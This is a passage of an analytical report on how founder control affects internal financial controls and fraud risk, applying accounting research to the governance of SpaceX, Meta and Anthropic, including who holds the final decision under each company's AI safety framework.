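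Reverse causation is harder to exclude. About three-quarters of the 36 frauds were under way when the auditor reported the weakness. Managers who are already falsifying the accounts have a reason to keep the accounting department weak, so the fraud could just as easily have caused the weakness. Donelson and colleagues also found that weaknesses did not predict frauds that began later. They take this as evidence that opportunity matters more than the managers' character, but the finding fits reverse causation equally well. They also did not match companies by age, which could contribute to both weak controls and fraud.

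### Founders run the companies most likely to have weak controls

*Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) examines 779 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between August 2002 and 2005. These companies tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker and more complex than others, and many were growing fast or restructuring. Several of these traits are typical of companies whose founders are still in charge.

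Suppose that 20% of young companies and 5% of old ones have a weakness, whoever runs them. Founders run 500 of 1,000 young companies and 100 of 1,000 old ones. Of the 600 founder-led companies, 105 (17.5%) will have a weakness, compared with 145 (10.4%) of the other 1,400. The odds ratio is 1.8, although founders have no effect.

The difference between young and old companies in the example is not extreme. PwC's *Material weakness disclosures in an IPO* (2021) found that an average of 43% of companies going public since 2016 disclosed a material weakness before listing. KPMG's figures for companies filing annual reports were 7% to 8%.

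Doyle and colleagues also found that company-wide problems were typical of small, young and financially weak companies, while problems in single accounts were typical of healthy companies with complex and changing operations. The weaknesses that predict fraud are therefore also the ones that a company's age and size are most likely to explain, so it is especially hard to isolate a founder's effect on them.

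Their sample is limited to companies that disclosed weaknesses. Rice and Weber found that large companies were more likely to hide a weakness and financially troubled ones more likely to admit it. Small, struggling companies may therefore dominate the sample partly because they report more of their weaknesses.

In *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?*, Cumming, Hass and colleagues (2022) studied 694 US companies that went public, using data from 2002 to 2018. In the three years after listing, companies with venture capital backing were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls, whether company-wide or in single accounts. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for the possibility that investors had picked better companies. When venture-backed companies did report a weakness, they were more likely to restate that year's accounts later,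 which the researchers take as a sign that their disclosures were more credible.

Both results could also arise if venture-backed companies reported only their most serious weaknesses. They would then report fewer weaknesses, and restatements would follow a larger share of those reports. But the researchers cite Wongsunwai's earlier finding that venture-backed companies had fewer restatements, so better controls seem the more likely explanation. Venture capitalists sit on the boards of the companies they finance and can sometimes replace the managers. A study that ignores them may attribute the effects of their supervision to founders. Its findings may also reveal little about founders who keep most of the votes, since investors cannot remove them as easily.

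### What better study designs can settle

Researchers can adjust for age by comparing founder-led companies only with others of the same age, which would bring the odds ratio in the invented example above down to 1. But adjusting for other factors can hide part of a founder's effect. Bentley-Goode, Newton and Thompson (2015), in *Business Strategy and Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, found that companies with an innovative "prospector" strategy were more likely to report weaknesses and less likely to fix them than companies focused on efficiency. If a founder chose that strategy, adjusting for it would hide some of the weaknesses the founder caused. But if the market would have led any chief executive to choose it, researchers who don't adjust for strategy would wrongly attribute the extra weaknesses to the founder.

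Company fixed effects are a statistical method that compares each company with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as its industry or early history. Founder status is also constant until the founder leaves, so the estimate depends entirely on companies that changed leaders. Those companies may have changed leaders because of an accounting problem, or because they had grown large enough to hire professional managers, who then improved the controls.

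New managers are also more likely to disclose old problems, as Rice and Weber found. Suppose 20% of companies have a weakness both before and after the founder leaves, but the share of those companies that report it rises from 20% to 40%. Reported weaknesses would double from 4% to 8% of all companies, and the founders would seem to have kept better controls than their successors.

A change imposed from outside is better evidence, because the company did not choose its timing. Suppose a new rule requires independent audit committees. The share of companies reporting weaknesses falls from 12% to 8% among those that have to change their committees, and from 10% to 8% among those that already complied. The second group's decline is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if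 nothing else affected the two groups differently. That is hard to establish for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed audit committees, certification and auditing at about the same time and also made weaknesses easier to detect.

Researchers also cannot use these events to test the effect of founder control directly, because the events do not change whether a founder runs the company. The deaths that Khanna, Kim and Lu used change who surrounds a chief executive, and the awards that Wu studied strengthen the finance chief. A founder's sudden death would change who runs the company, but it would also disrupt the company in other ways.

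### How little governance adds to a prediction

If governance traits strongly affect the accounts, they should help to predict restatements. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2022), in *How important is corporate governance?*, tested this with more than 100 traits, covering boards, financial expertise, executive pay, takeover defences and institutional shareholders. They used a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees and can find patterns such as a trait that matters only when another is present. They developed the restatement models on data from 2001 to 2012 and tested them on the next three years.

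Models using ordinary company characteristics predicted restatements better than assuming every company had the average risk. Adding the governance traits reduced the errors slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Gow and colleagues found little support for a strong causal effect of governance on restatements or on most of the other outcomes they tested. Still, financial expertise on the board and executive pay were among the more important predictors of restatements. The result for expertise is consistent with Agrawal and Chadha's findings.

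They acknowledge that the traits that matter may be ones researchers cannot easily measure, such as a founder's authority over the accounting staff. American companies may also be too similar in their governance for differences to show.

A real effect can also add almost nothing to a prediction when the event is rare. Suppose founders run 20% of companies, and 7% of those misstate their accounts, compared with 5% of the others. Someone who ignored founder status would assign every company the average risk of 5.4%. Using founder status would reduce the average squared prediction error by only about 0.13%, even though founder-led companies had a 40% higher risk. The results of Gow and colleagues are good evidence against using governance scores to predict restatements, but they do not rule out an effect of this size.

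## SpaceX and Meta: one founder with most of the votes

Averages over thousands of companies are a poor guide to any one company, especially one whose founder has far more control than most founders do. SpaceX and Meta both have such founders, and both develop advanced AI. SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, along with its Grok models and the social network X. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own AI models.

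Five questions help show how far anyone else can restrain the founder. Who can remove the chief executive? Who chooses the directors and the audit committee? Which stock exchange rules does the company skip? What has it disclosed about its internal controls? Who makes the final decision under its safety framework, the published policy on which tests an AI model must pass and which safeguards it must have?

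### Votes and ownership

SpaceX sells Class A shares to the public, with one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and have the same claim on dividends. They turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them, with exceptions for family members, trusts and some other recipients. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for its June 2026 listing, gives the share counts needed to work out the position of its founder, Elon Musk, after the sale:

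votes = 0.849 billion + 10 × 5.219 billion = 53.04 billion, out of 64.34 billion (82.4%)

ownership = 0.849 billion + 5.219 billion = 6.07 billion shares, out of 13.08 billion (46.4%)

The wedge is therefore 36 percentage points.

SpaceX raised $75 billion from investors, and Musk gave up less than one percentage point of the votes, whether or not his options are counted. The same prospectus puts his votes before the listing at 85.1%, which includes 350 million Class B shares that he has an option to buy. The 82.4% excludes those shares, and including them brings his votes after the listing to 84.4%. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for European buyers, leaves the options out and gives 84.3% before and 83.6% after. The remaining differences between the documents seem to come from the dates used for the share counts. SpaceX (2026) later announced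 that the underwriters had used their right to buy extra shares, which lowers the 82.4% to 82.3%.

Musk has not yet earned 1.3 billion of his Class B shares, but he can already vote them. He earns one billion of them in stages as SpaceX's market value rises to $7.5 trillion, and only if the company has established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth. If he never earns any of these shares, his real stake is 40.5% and the wedge is 42 points. The unearned shares carry a fifth of the votes, though he would still have 78% without them.

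Meta has the same ten-to-one arrangement. When it listed as Facebook in 2012, other early holders also had super-voting shares. Wang and Binnie describe how the votes became more concentrated as early investors sold. By early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, had about 61% of the votes and owned about 13.5% of the company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes through similar shares, but neither has been chief executive since 2019.

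| | Musk at SpaceX | Zuckerberg at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 82.4% | about 61% |
| Share of ownership | 46.4% | about 13.5% |
| Wedge | 36 points | about 47 points |
| Founder's part of a $1 million loss | $464,000 | about $135,000 |
| Smallest stake that still controls a board majority | about 3.6% | about 9.1% |

Musk has more votes, but Zuckerberg has the wider wedge between votes and ownership and would bear much less of any loss. Some research on dual-class family firms suggests that the wedge makes founders careless with other people's money. If so, Meta is the more worrying case. Both wedges are well above the median of 28 points that Forst and Hettler found at American dual-class companies.

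The last row shows how far each founder could sell down his stake and still keep control. Suppose Zuckerberg holds all the ten-vote shares, which is nearly true, and they make up a fraction *s* of the company. He has a majority of the votes as long as 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, so *s* must be more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%.

A separate rule would let Musk keep control with an even smaller stake. Class B holders, voting on their own, elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. People other than Musk hold about 477 million Class B shares. Any shares Musk sold would normally turn into Class A, so he would keep a majority of Class B as long as he held slightly more than 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of the company. He would then have about 22% of all the votes and could still choose most of the board.

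The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this rule in a letter to SpaceX shortly before the listing. It pointed out that the right to elect 51% of the directors does not depend on the ten-to-one votes and lasts as long as a single Class B share exists.

### Who can remove the chief executive

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair. Under the company's charter, only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him from the board or from the posts of chief executive and chair. He holds 91.6% of those shares. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several investment funds write that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting for his own removal.

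Meta's directors, unlike SpaceX's, have the ordinary legal power to dismiss their chief executive. Zuckerberg could then use his majority of the votes to replace them, so they would probably lose a fight with him, but he would have to overturn their decision in public. This power matters most in an emergency, when a few days without the founder in charge might be enough to preserve records or stop a transaction.

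A standard measure of CEO power, the chief executive's share of top executives' pay, would miss most of Musk's power at SpaceX. In 2025 the company paid him $54,080, compared with $85.8 million for its president, Gwynne Shotwell, and $9.8 million for its finance chief, Bret Johnsen. Researchers who use pay share would rank Musk among the weakest chief executives in any sample, and they may also misclassify other founders who are powerful enough not to need a salary.

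### The companies' case for founder control

SpaceX argues that Musk's large stake gives him a financial reason to help the company succeed, and describes his leadership and technical vision as critical to the company. It also defends the obstacles to a takeover, arguing that a bidder who must first negotiate with the board is likely to offer better terms. Some of its plans, such as settling Mars, would take decades, and it warns investors that it may choose long-term projects over more profitable short-term ones. Shareholders with ordinary voting power might well stop such projects.

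Zuckerberg has made a similar argument from experience, telling employees in 2019 that he would have been fired several times without control of the votes. In 2006, when Facebook was two years old, Yahoo offered about $1 billion for it, and most of the people around him wanted to sell. Meta's market value has since exceeded $1 trillion.

This is a reasonable defence of letting a founder decide strategy, although people more easily remember the founders who were right to refuse an offer than those who were wrong. It does not justify also letting the founder control the people who check the accounts. A company could give its founder the final say on whether to go to Mars and still let outside shareholders elect the audit committee.

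### Directors, committees and exchange rules

Musk, Shotwell, Antonio Gracias, Donald Harrison and Luke Nosek were to hold the five Class B seats at the listing. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, for which SpaceX named Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Musk has more than four-fifths of the total vote, so he decides those elections too.

SpaceX is a controlled company, so it does not have to have a majority of independent directors, but its board classed five of the eight as independent. It does use the exemption that lets non-independent directors sit on the committee that oversees executive pay and recommends directors. One of the committee's three members, Gracias, is not independent. He runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. xAI's subsidiaries paid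 $1.9 billion under them in the first four months of 2026. Gracias therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Musk, whose pay he helps to decide.

No exemption applies to the audit committee. It started with two members, Glein and Jurvetson, and SpaceX has a year from listing to add a third. Glein chairs it and is its designated financial expert. Having a financial expert is encouraging, but the official definition is broader than the one Agrawal and Chadha used, and an expert may make less difference under a chief executive as powerful as Musk.

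Under a new policy, the committee reviews deals between SpaceX and its insiders, though the policy approves some kinds in advance. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services in 2025 from Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX also pays a security company that Musk owns. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to compete with the company and to take some business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to it first.

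The position of the finance chief, Johnsen, is another weak point. Musk and Shotwell have historically set his base salary. The pay committee will now set it, but will consult Musk. A finance chief whose pay depends on the chief executive is more exposed to the kind of pressure that Feng and colleagues described, though nothing in the filing suggests that Musk has applied any.

Most of Meta's directors, and all members of its audit committee, are independent by the stock exchange's definition, but Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board. Before 2019, Meta used its status as a controlled company to avoid having an independent nominating committee, and the full board, which Zuckerberg chairs, picked the candidates. Meta ended that arrangement because of a government order on privacy.

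### Taking the founder to court

A derivative suit is a claim that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its own managers or directors for harming it. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, to bring such a suit. SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but of the large holders and directors listed in the prospectus's table, only Musk and Gracias (through Valor's funds) reach it alone.

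Meta's shareholders have been able to sue more easily. Several of them, including a California teachers' pension fund, brought a derivative suit in Delaware, though none held close to 3% of the company. The suit accused Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of failing to oversee Meta's handling of user data. It went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day.

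SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains the rules for other disputes. Shareholders must first take claims about the company's governance or about securities law to the Texas Business Court. Arbitration applies only if another court finally refuses to transfer a case there, although critics often describe the rules simply as compulsory arbitration. If a court will not enforce the arbitration clause, the case goes to a federal court in Houston or, failing that, to the state courts of the surrounding county. Shareholders also give up jury trials and, wherever the case ends up, class actions, in which many investors sue together. SpaceX says these rules are lawful but concedes that courts may strike some down.

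The ban on class actions could matter more than the arbitration clause. An investor who lost $2,000 because of false accounts will not pay for an individual lawsuit. Shareholder suits also expose accounting fraud, as in some of the cases Donelson and colleagues counted. With fewer suits, a fraud at SpaceX would be more likely to stay hidden.

### What the companies disclose about their financial controls

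SpaceX reports no material weakness in its internal controls, but it says it "cannot conclude" that it has none, because it has not tested the controls to the standard that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires and lacks comprehensive documentation of them. It acknowledges that its controls do not yet meet all the requirements for a listed company and that it has found some deficiencies, which it does not describe.

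Private companies don't have to make this assessment, so the warning is fairly ordinary. SpaceX's record looks better than that of the many companies that disclose an actual material weakness before listing, but its controls are untested, so there is little evidence of whether they work.

Several features of SpaceX make weaknesses more likely. It lost $4.9 billion in 2025. It bought xAI less than a year after xAI bought X, so its accounts now combine three businesses. The AI business still needs controls suited to a larger organization, and SpaceX reports that many of the integration steps are incomplete. If SpaceX later reports a weakness, Musk's control will be only one of several possible causes.

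Investors should get management's first assessment of SpaceX's internal controls, and the auditor's first opinion on them, in early 2028, with the second annual report after the listing. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal unchanged, the five-year wait it includes could delay the auditor's opinion until the next decade.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, wrote to the SEC four days after the listing. The group objected that the filing did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger. The filing does refer in general terms to personnel changes and the risk of leadership turnover. Co-founders are among the few people in a company whose standing does not depend entirely on the chief executive, so their departure would tend to leave Musk with fewer colleagues able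 to contradict him.

Meta's record is much longer. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, first gave an opinion on the company's internal controls with the 2013 accounts and found them effective every year through the 2024 accounts. This is decent evidence that a company can have both a controlling founder and sound bookkeeping, but it is not conclusive, since weak controls often go unreported.

Meta's auditor also gave clean opinions for years in which other controls at the company failed. In July 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. The SEC said that Facebook had described misuse as only a possibility for more than two years after learning of it, and that it had no procedure for passing what its staff found to the people who wrote its public filings. Facebook neither admitted nor denied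 the charges. The auditor's opinions did not cover how the company protected its users' data.

### The 2019 privacy order

The misuse involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new 20-year order, which a federal court approved in April 2020. The FTC said it wanted to end the "unfettered control" over privacy decisions held by Zuckerberg, whom shareholders cannot remove.

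The order requires a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses them and, according to the FTC's announcement, only a supermajority of the board can remove them. The company must also appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The privacy committee approves these officers and only it can dismiss them, so Zuckerberg cannot fire the people who check his decisions on privacy. The officers must review every new product or feature that affects user data before it launches.

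An outside assessor examines the programme every two years and meets the committee every quarter. The assessor must do its own testing and may not rely mainly on what managers tell it. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme meets the order's requirements, and anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties. This resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that executives personally certify accounts.

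These measures address two weak points that the accounting research identified. The assessor gives the privacy committee a source of information that Zuckerberg does not control, and the compliance officers can refuse him without losing their jobs. But the order does not change Zuckerberg's voting power. Meta's directors face election every year, so he can decline to re-elect a committee member he could not dismiss.

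Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model intact and let the company decide how much user data to collect. A committee can make sure the company follows its privacy procedures, but it has less influence over how the company chooses to use the data.

The record since then is mixed. Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy by early 2025. But in May 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to comply fully with the order, and said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses serious enough to put the public at risk. The agency also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and to stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed the privacy programme was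 sound. Meta rejected the accusations and challenged the agency's power to rewrite the order.

In September 2025 a former head of security at WhatsApp sued Meta, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that the company retaliated against him after he raised the problem with senior executives, including Zuckerberg. Meta disputes his account. If he is right, protecting a few designated compliance officers did not help an employee outside that group.

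The FTC's complaint shows that the assessor was willing to report bad news, which counts in the order's favour. It also shows that a well-funded programme with protected staff still had serious gaps after three years. Nobody can observe how Meta would have behaved without the order, so the order's effect on privacy is uncertain.

Musk accepted a milder version of such a control at Tesla in 2018, after the SEC accused him of misleading investors with posts about taking the company private. He settled without admitting or denying the charge, paid $20 million, stepped down as chair for three years and agreed to let Tesla approve some of his public statements in advance. The settlement does not apply to SpaceX, where the charter protects his role as chair. Research on chair-CEOs gives little reason to think that separating the roles at Tesla did much by itself. The FTC's order was more ambitious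 because it protected particular people from the founder and gave them their own source of information.

### The last word on AI safety

Neither company has a comparable arrangement for deciding whether an AI model is safe to train or release. At SpaceX, management is directly responsible for assessing and controlling risks, and the board oversees the process. The prospectus provides for two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and neither committee's listed duties include AI safety. xAI's risk management framework, published in August 2025, provides for "risk owners" within the company who are responsible for reducing particular dangers. They work for a business that Musk runs, without the kind of protection Meta's compliance officers have. If they disagreed with him about a release, they could appeal only to a board that he elects and that cannot remove him.

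The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework sorts models by the danger they could pose. Meta promises not to release a "high" risk model until it has reduced the risk, and to stop developing a "critical" risk model if it cannot reduce the risk. Internal and external researchers contribute to the classification, but senior decision-makers at Meta review it, and they answer to Zuckerberg. The privacy order applies to AI products that use people's data, so its compliance officers may have to review a new chatbot feature. They would check what the feature does with users' information, but would have no authority to block a model on the grounds that it could help someone build a weapon.

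SpaceX lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that may affect it. Both require large AI developers to publish their safety policies and to report serious incidents. Neither requires a developer to give the final decision on a model to someone the chief executive cannot fire.

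## Anthropic: seven founders and a trust

At SpaceX and Meta, one founder can outvote everyone else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, splits that power between its seven co-founders and a group of outside trustees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one vote among the seven. The trustees choose most of the board, but the founders have several ways to resist them.

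### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
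| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Founder LLC's members are Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) points out. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. The 50.1% stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how few the founders own.

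The seven founders own a fairly small part of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings at the end of September, including some stock options, as 241 to 245 million shares each, or 1.70 billion in total. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, when the shares closed at about $97, 17% above the $83 offering price.

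ownership ≈ 1.70 billion × $97 ÷ $1.75 trillion ≈ 9%

The wedge is therefore a little over 40 percentage points, between Musk's 36 and Zuckerberg's 47. Together the founders would bear about $94,000 of a $1 million loss, and Amodei alone about $14,000. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which leaves them less to gain from inflating the share price but also less to lose from a careless decision.

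The Long-Term Benefit Trust dates from 2023. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose their own successors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

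### Who chooses the directors

The board has seven seats. Class F and Class A shareholders vote together on three, so the founders decide who fills them. The first two of these are for Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust elects the other four directors, but it can freely choose only three. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust cannot appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

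The trust can lose its board majority if a single seat is empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, a statement the business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes in assessing the trust's real influence. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), his seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three others. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties.

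The audit committee consists entirely of independent directors, which excludes the Amodeis because both are executives. At most five directors are therefore eligible, and the trust elected four of them, so any committee of three must include at least two people elected by the trust. At SpaceX and Meta, the founder's votes decide who is available for the committee. Anthropic's board in October also included Chris Liddell, whom loops infers to be one of the trust's appointees. He would count as a financial expert under Agrawal and Chadha's definition because he was finance chief of Microsoft and then of General Motors.

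Anthropic is a controlled company, which UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* attributes to the trust's power to elect most of the board. Most of Anthropic's directors are still independent, as are all members of its pay committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the controlled-company exemption for its nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. That committee can block the trust's choice of the fourth director, and a founder can sit on it because the trust's power makes Anthropic eligible for the exemption.

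### If the trustees want to replace the chief executive

Suppose the trustees decide that Amodei is taking too many risks with a new model, and all seven founders disagree.

1. The trustees have no power to dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They need a majority of the board, which means four votes if all seven directors take part.
2. The three directers whom the trust chose freely vote to dismiss him. If one of them refuses, the trustees can replace that director and try again. The Amodeis and the third founder-elected director vote to keep him.
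3. The seventh director has the deciding vote. The trustees nominated this person but cannot remove them without the nominating committee's consent. The founders cannot simply vote the director out either, because the seat belongs to the trust.
4. If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three and Amodei stays. The founders could prolong the vacancy by having the nominating committee reject the trust's candidates. But if he had to abstain because the vote concerned his own job, he would lose by three to two.
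5. If the board does dismiss him, he still has his seat as a director, because the founders control it. He also keeps his vote in Founder LLC unless the dismissal was for "cause".

The founders could then try to dissolve the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, a repost of an NPR report, states that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. If the Class F share counts towards that majority, the seven founders acting together could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support.

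Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trustees' control in a dispute over safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a close reading of the prospectus on his blog thezvi, also concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably use their Class E shares. Before the prospectus was public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

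Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have shown they care about something besides their own wealth. But most employees still have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, so a safety delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost them about $23 billion.

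Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could dissolve the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Under the new rules, outside investors cannot do so without the founders, and a single founder who sides with the trustees can prevent it.

### If four founders oppose the chief executive

Suppose four of the founders want Amodei out. They control the Class F share, so at the next election they can fill three board seats with their own candidates and remove both Amodeis from the board. They would still be one vote short of dismissing him as chief executive, so they would need at least one of the four directors the trust elected. If all four support Amodei, he keeps his job against the wishes of most of his co-founders.

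The four cannot expel him from Founder LLC for disagreeing with them. Members can lose their place if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Amodei also starts with an advantage. If his sister votes with him and all seven founders vote, his opponents need four of the other five to win. If one founder abstains and the rest split three to three, nobody has a majority. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Class F votes then generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote. If 60% of Class A votes were for replacing him as a director, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and he would lose his seat. A deadlock among the founders would thus give ordinary investors a say that they almost never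 have otherwise.

Amodei is therefore much easier to remove than Musk. The trustees and four founders can easily remove him if they agree, but neither group can be sure of doing so without the other.

### When founders leave

The founders' special vote begins to expire when two or fewer of them, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. A transition period follows, and the employees' Class E shares expire along with the Class F share.

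Until then, as founders leave, fewer of them are needed to direct the 50.1%. It takes four while six or seven remain, three while four or five remain, and two when only three remain. If the Amodeis were among the last three, the two siblings could together decide every general shareholder vote.

According to KSL, Anthropic will have a staggered board after the Class F share expires. Only some of the directors on such a board face election each year, so outsiders need longer to replace them. The trust would still elect most of the directors, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on. But he doubts that it will focus on safety, because the trustees seem to him to have been chosen more for good corporate governance than for knowledge of AI risk.

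### Protection from investors and from founders

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and need protection from investors who might press for quick profits. It warns shareholders that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. As evidence that it will give up revenue, it says it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

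Anthropic's legal form also helps. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people affected by its conduct and with a stated public purpose. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

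Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. A founder who wants to release a model early could argue that humanity is better off if a careful company leads the field, and a trustee who wants to wait could also cite the public benefit. The legal form permits either choice, so the outcome depends on who controls the board.

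Judging by its voting rules, Anthropic is well protected from its investors. It is much less protected from its own founders, because the trust securely controls only three board seats and the founders may be able to abolish the trust if they all agree. The critics have the better argument on this point. But getting all seven founders to agree would be hard, and they have already left OpenAI over differences about how to develop AI. Some of them might well do something similar if they thought a colleague was being reckless.

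### A brother as chief executive and a sister as chair

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei chairs the board. She is also the company's president, so she works under him while leading the board that supervises him. A study of CEO duality would record only that different people hold the roles of chief executive and chair. Duality predicts misstatements poorly even in ordinary companies, and it would be especially misleading here.

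Other measures of CEO power also do badly. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million and his sister's was $16.4 million, so an index based on the pay gap would rate the team as equals. That fairly describes the founders' votes, but the index doesn't measure how the siblings would act together. Bedford and colleagues' index might do better because it counts the chief executive's social ties to the nominating committee.

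Amodei has led Anthropic since it began in 2021, so Khanna and colleagues' measure would count every director as connected to him, including those the trust selected. This would overstate his influence over them. Cumming, Hernandez and Ji would probably class Anthropic as family-governed, but few companies in that small group are likely to have resembled it.

### Financial controls

Neither The Straits Times nor Financial Express mentions a material weakness in its article on the prospectus. This is only slight evidence that Anthropic disclosed none, because both articles are about votes and ownership and might well have left out an accounting problem.

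A weakness in Anthropic's internal controls would not be surprising. The company is five years old and has grown extremely fast, two traits that Doyle and colleagues associated with weak controls. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. Its accounts are also complicated. It reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72 billion came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Such estimates can be wrong by very large amounts even when no money is missing.

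Anthropic is too big to be an emerging growth company, so it cannot use that exemption from the auditor's report on controls. Investors should see management's first assessment and the auditor's first opinion in early 2028, at about the same time as SpaceX's. If the SEC adopts the five-year wait it proposed in May, the auditor's opinion may not arrive until 2032. Until then, investors would have to rely on management's assessment and on an audit committee drawn mostly from the trust's directors.

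### The last word on AI safety

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough for release. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval. Changes to the policy required the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

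Kaplan took over as responsible scaling officer from McCandlish in October 2024, so both people with the final decision were founders. A founder in that post can refuse the chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee could, because he has a fortune of more than $20 billion and an equal vote in Founder LLC. But he also built the company with the person he may have to refuse, and he would lose a great deal of money if a delay damaged it.

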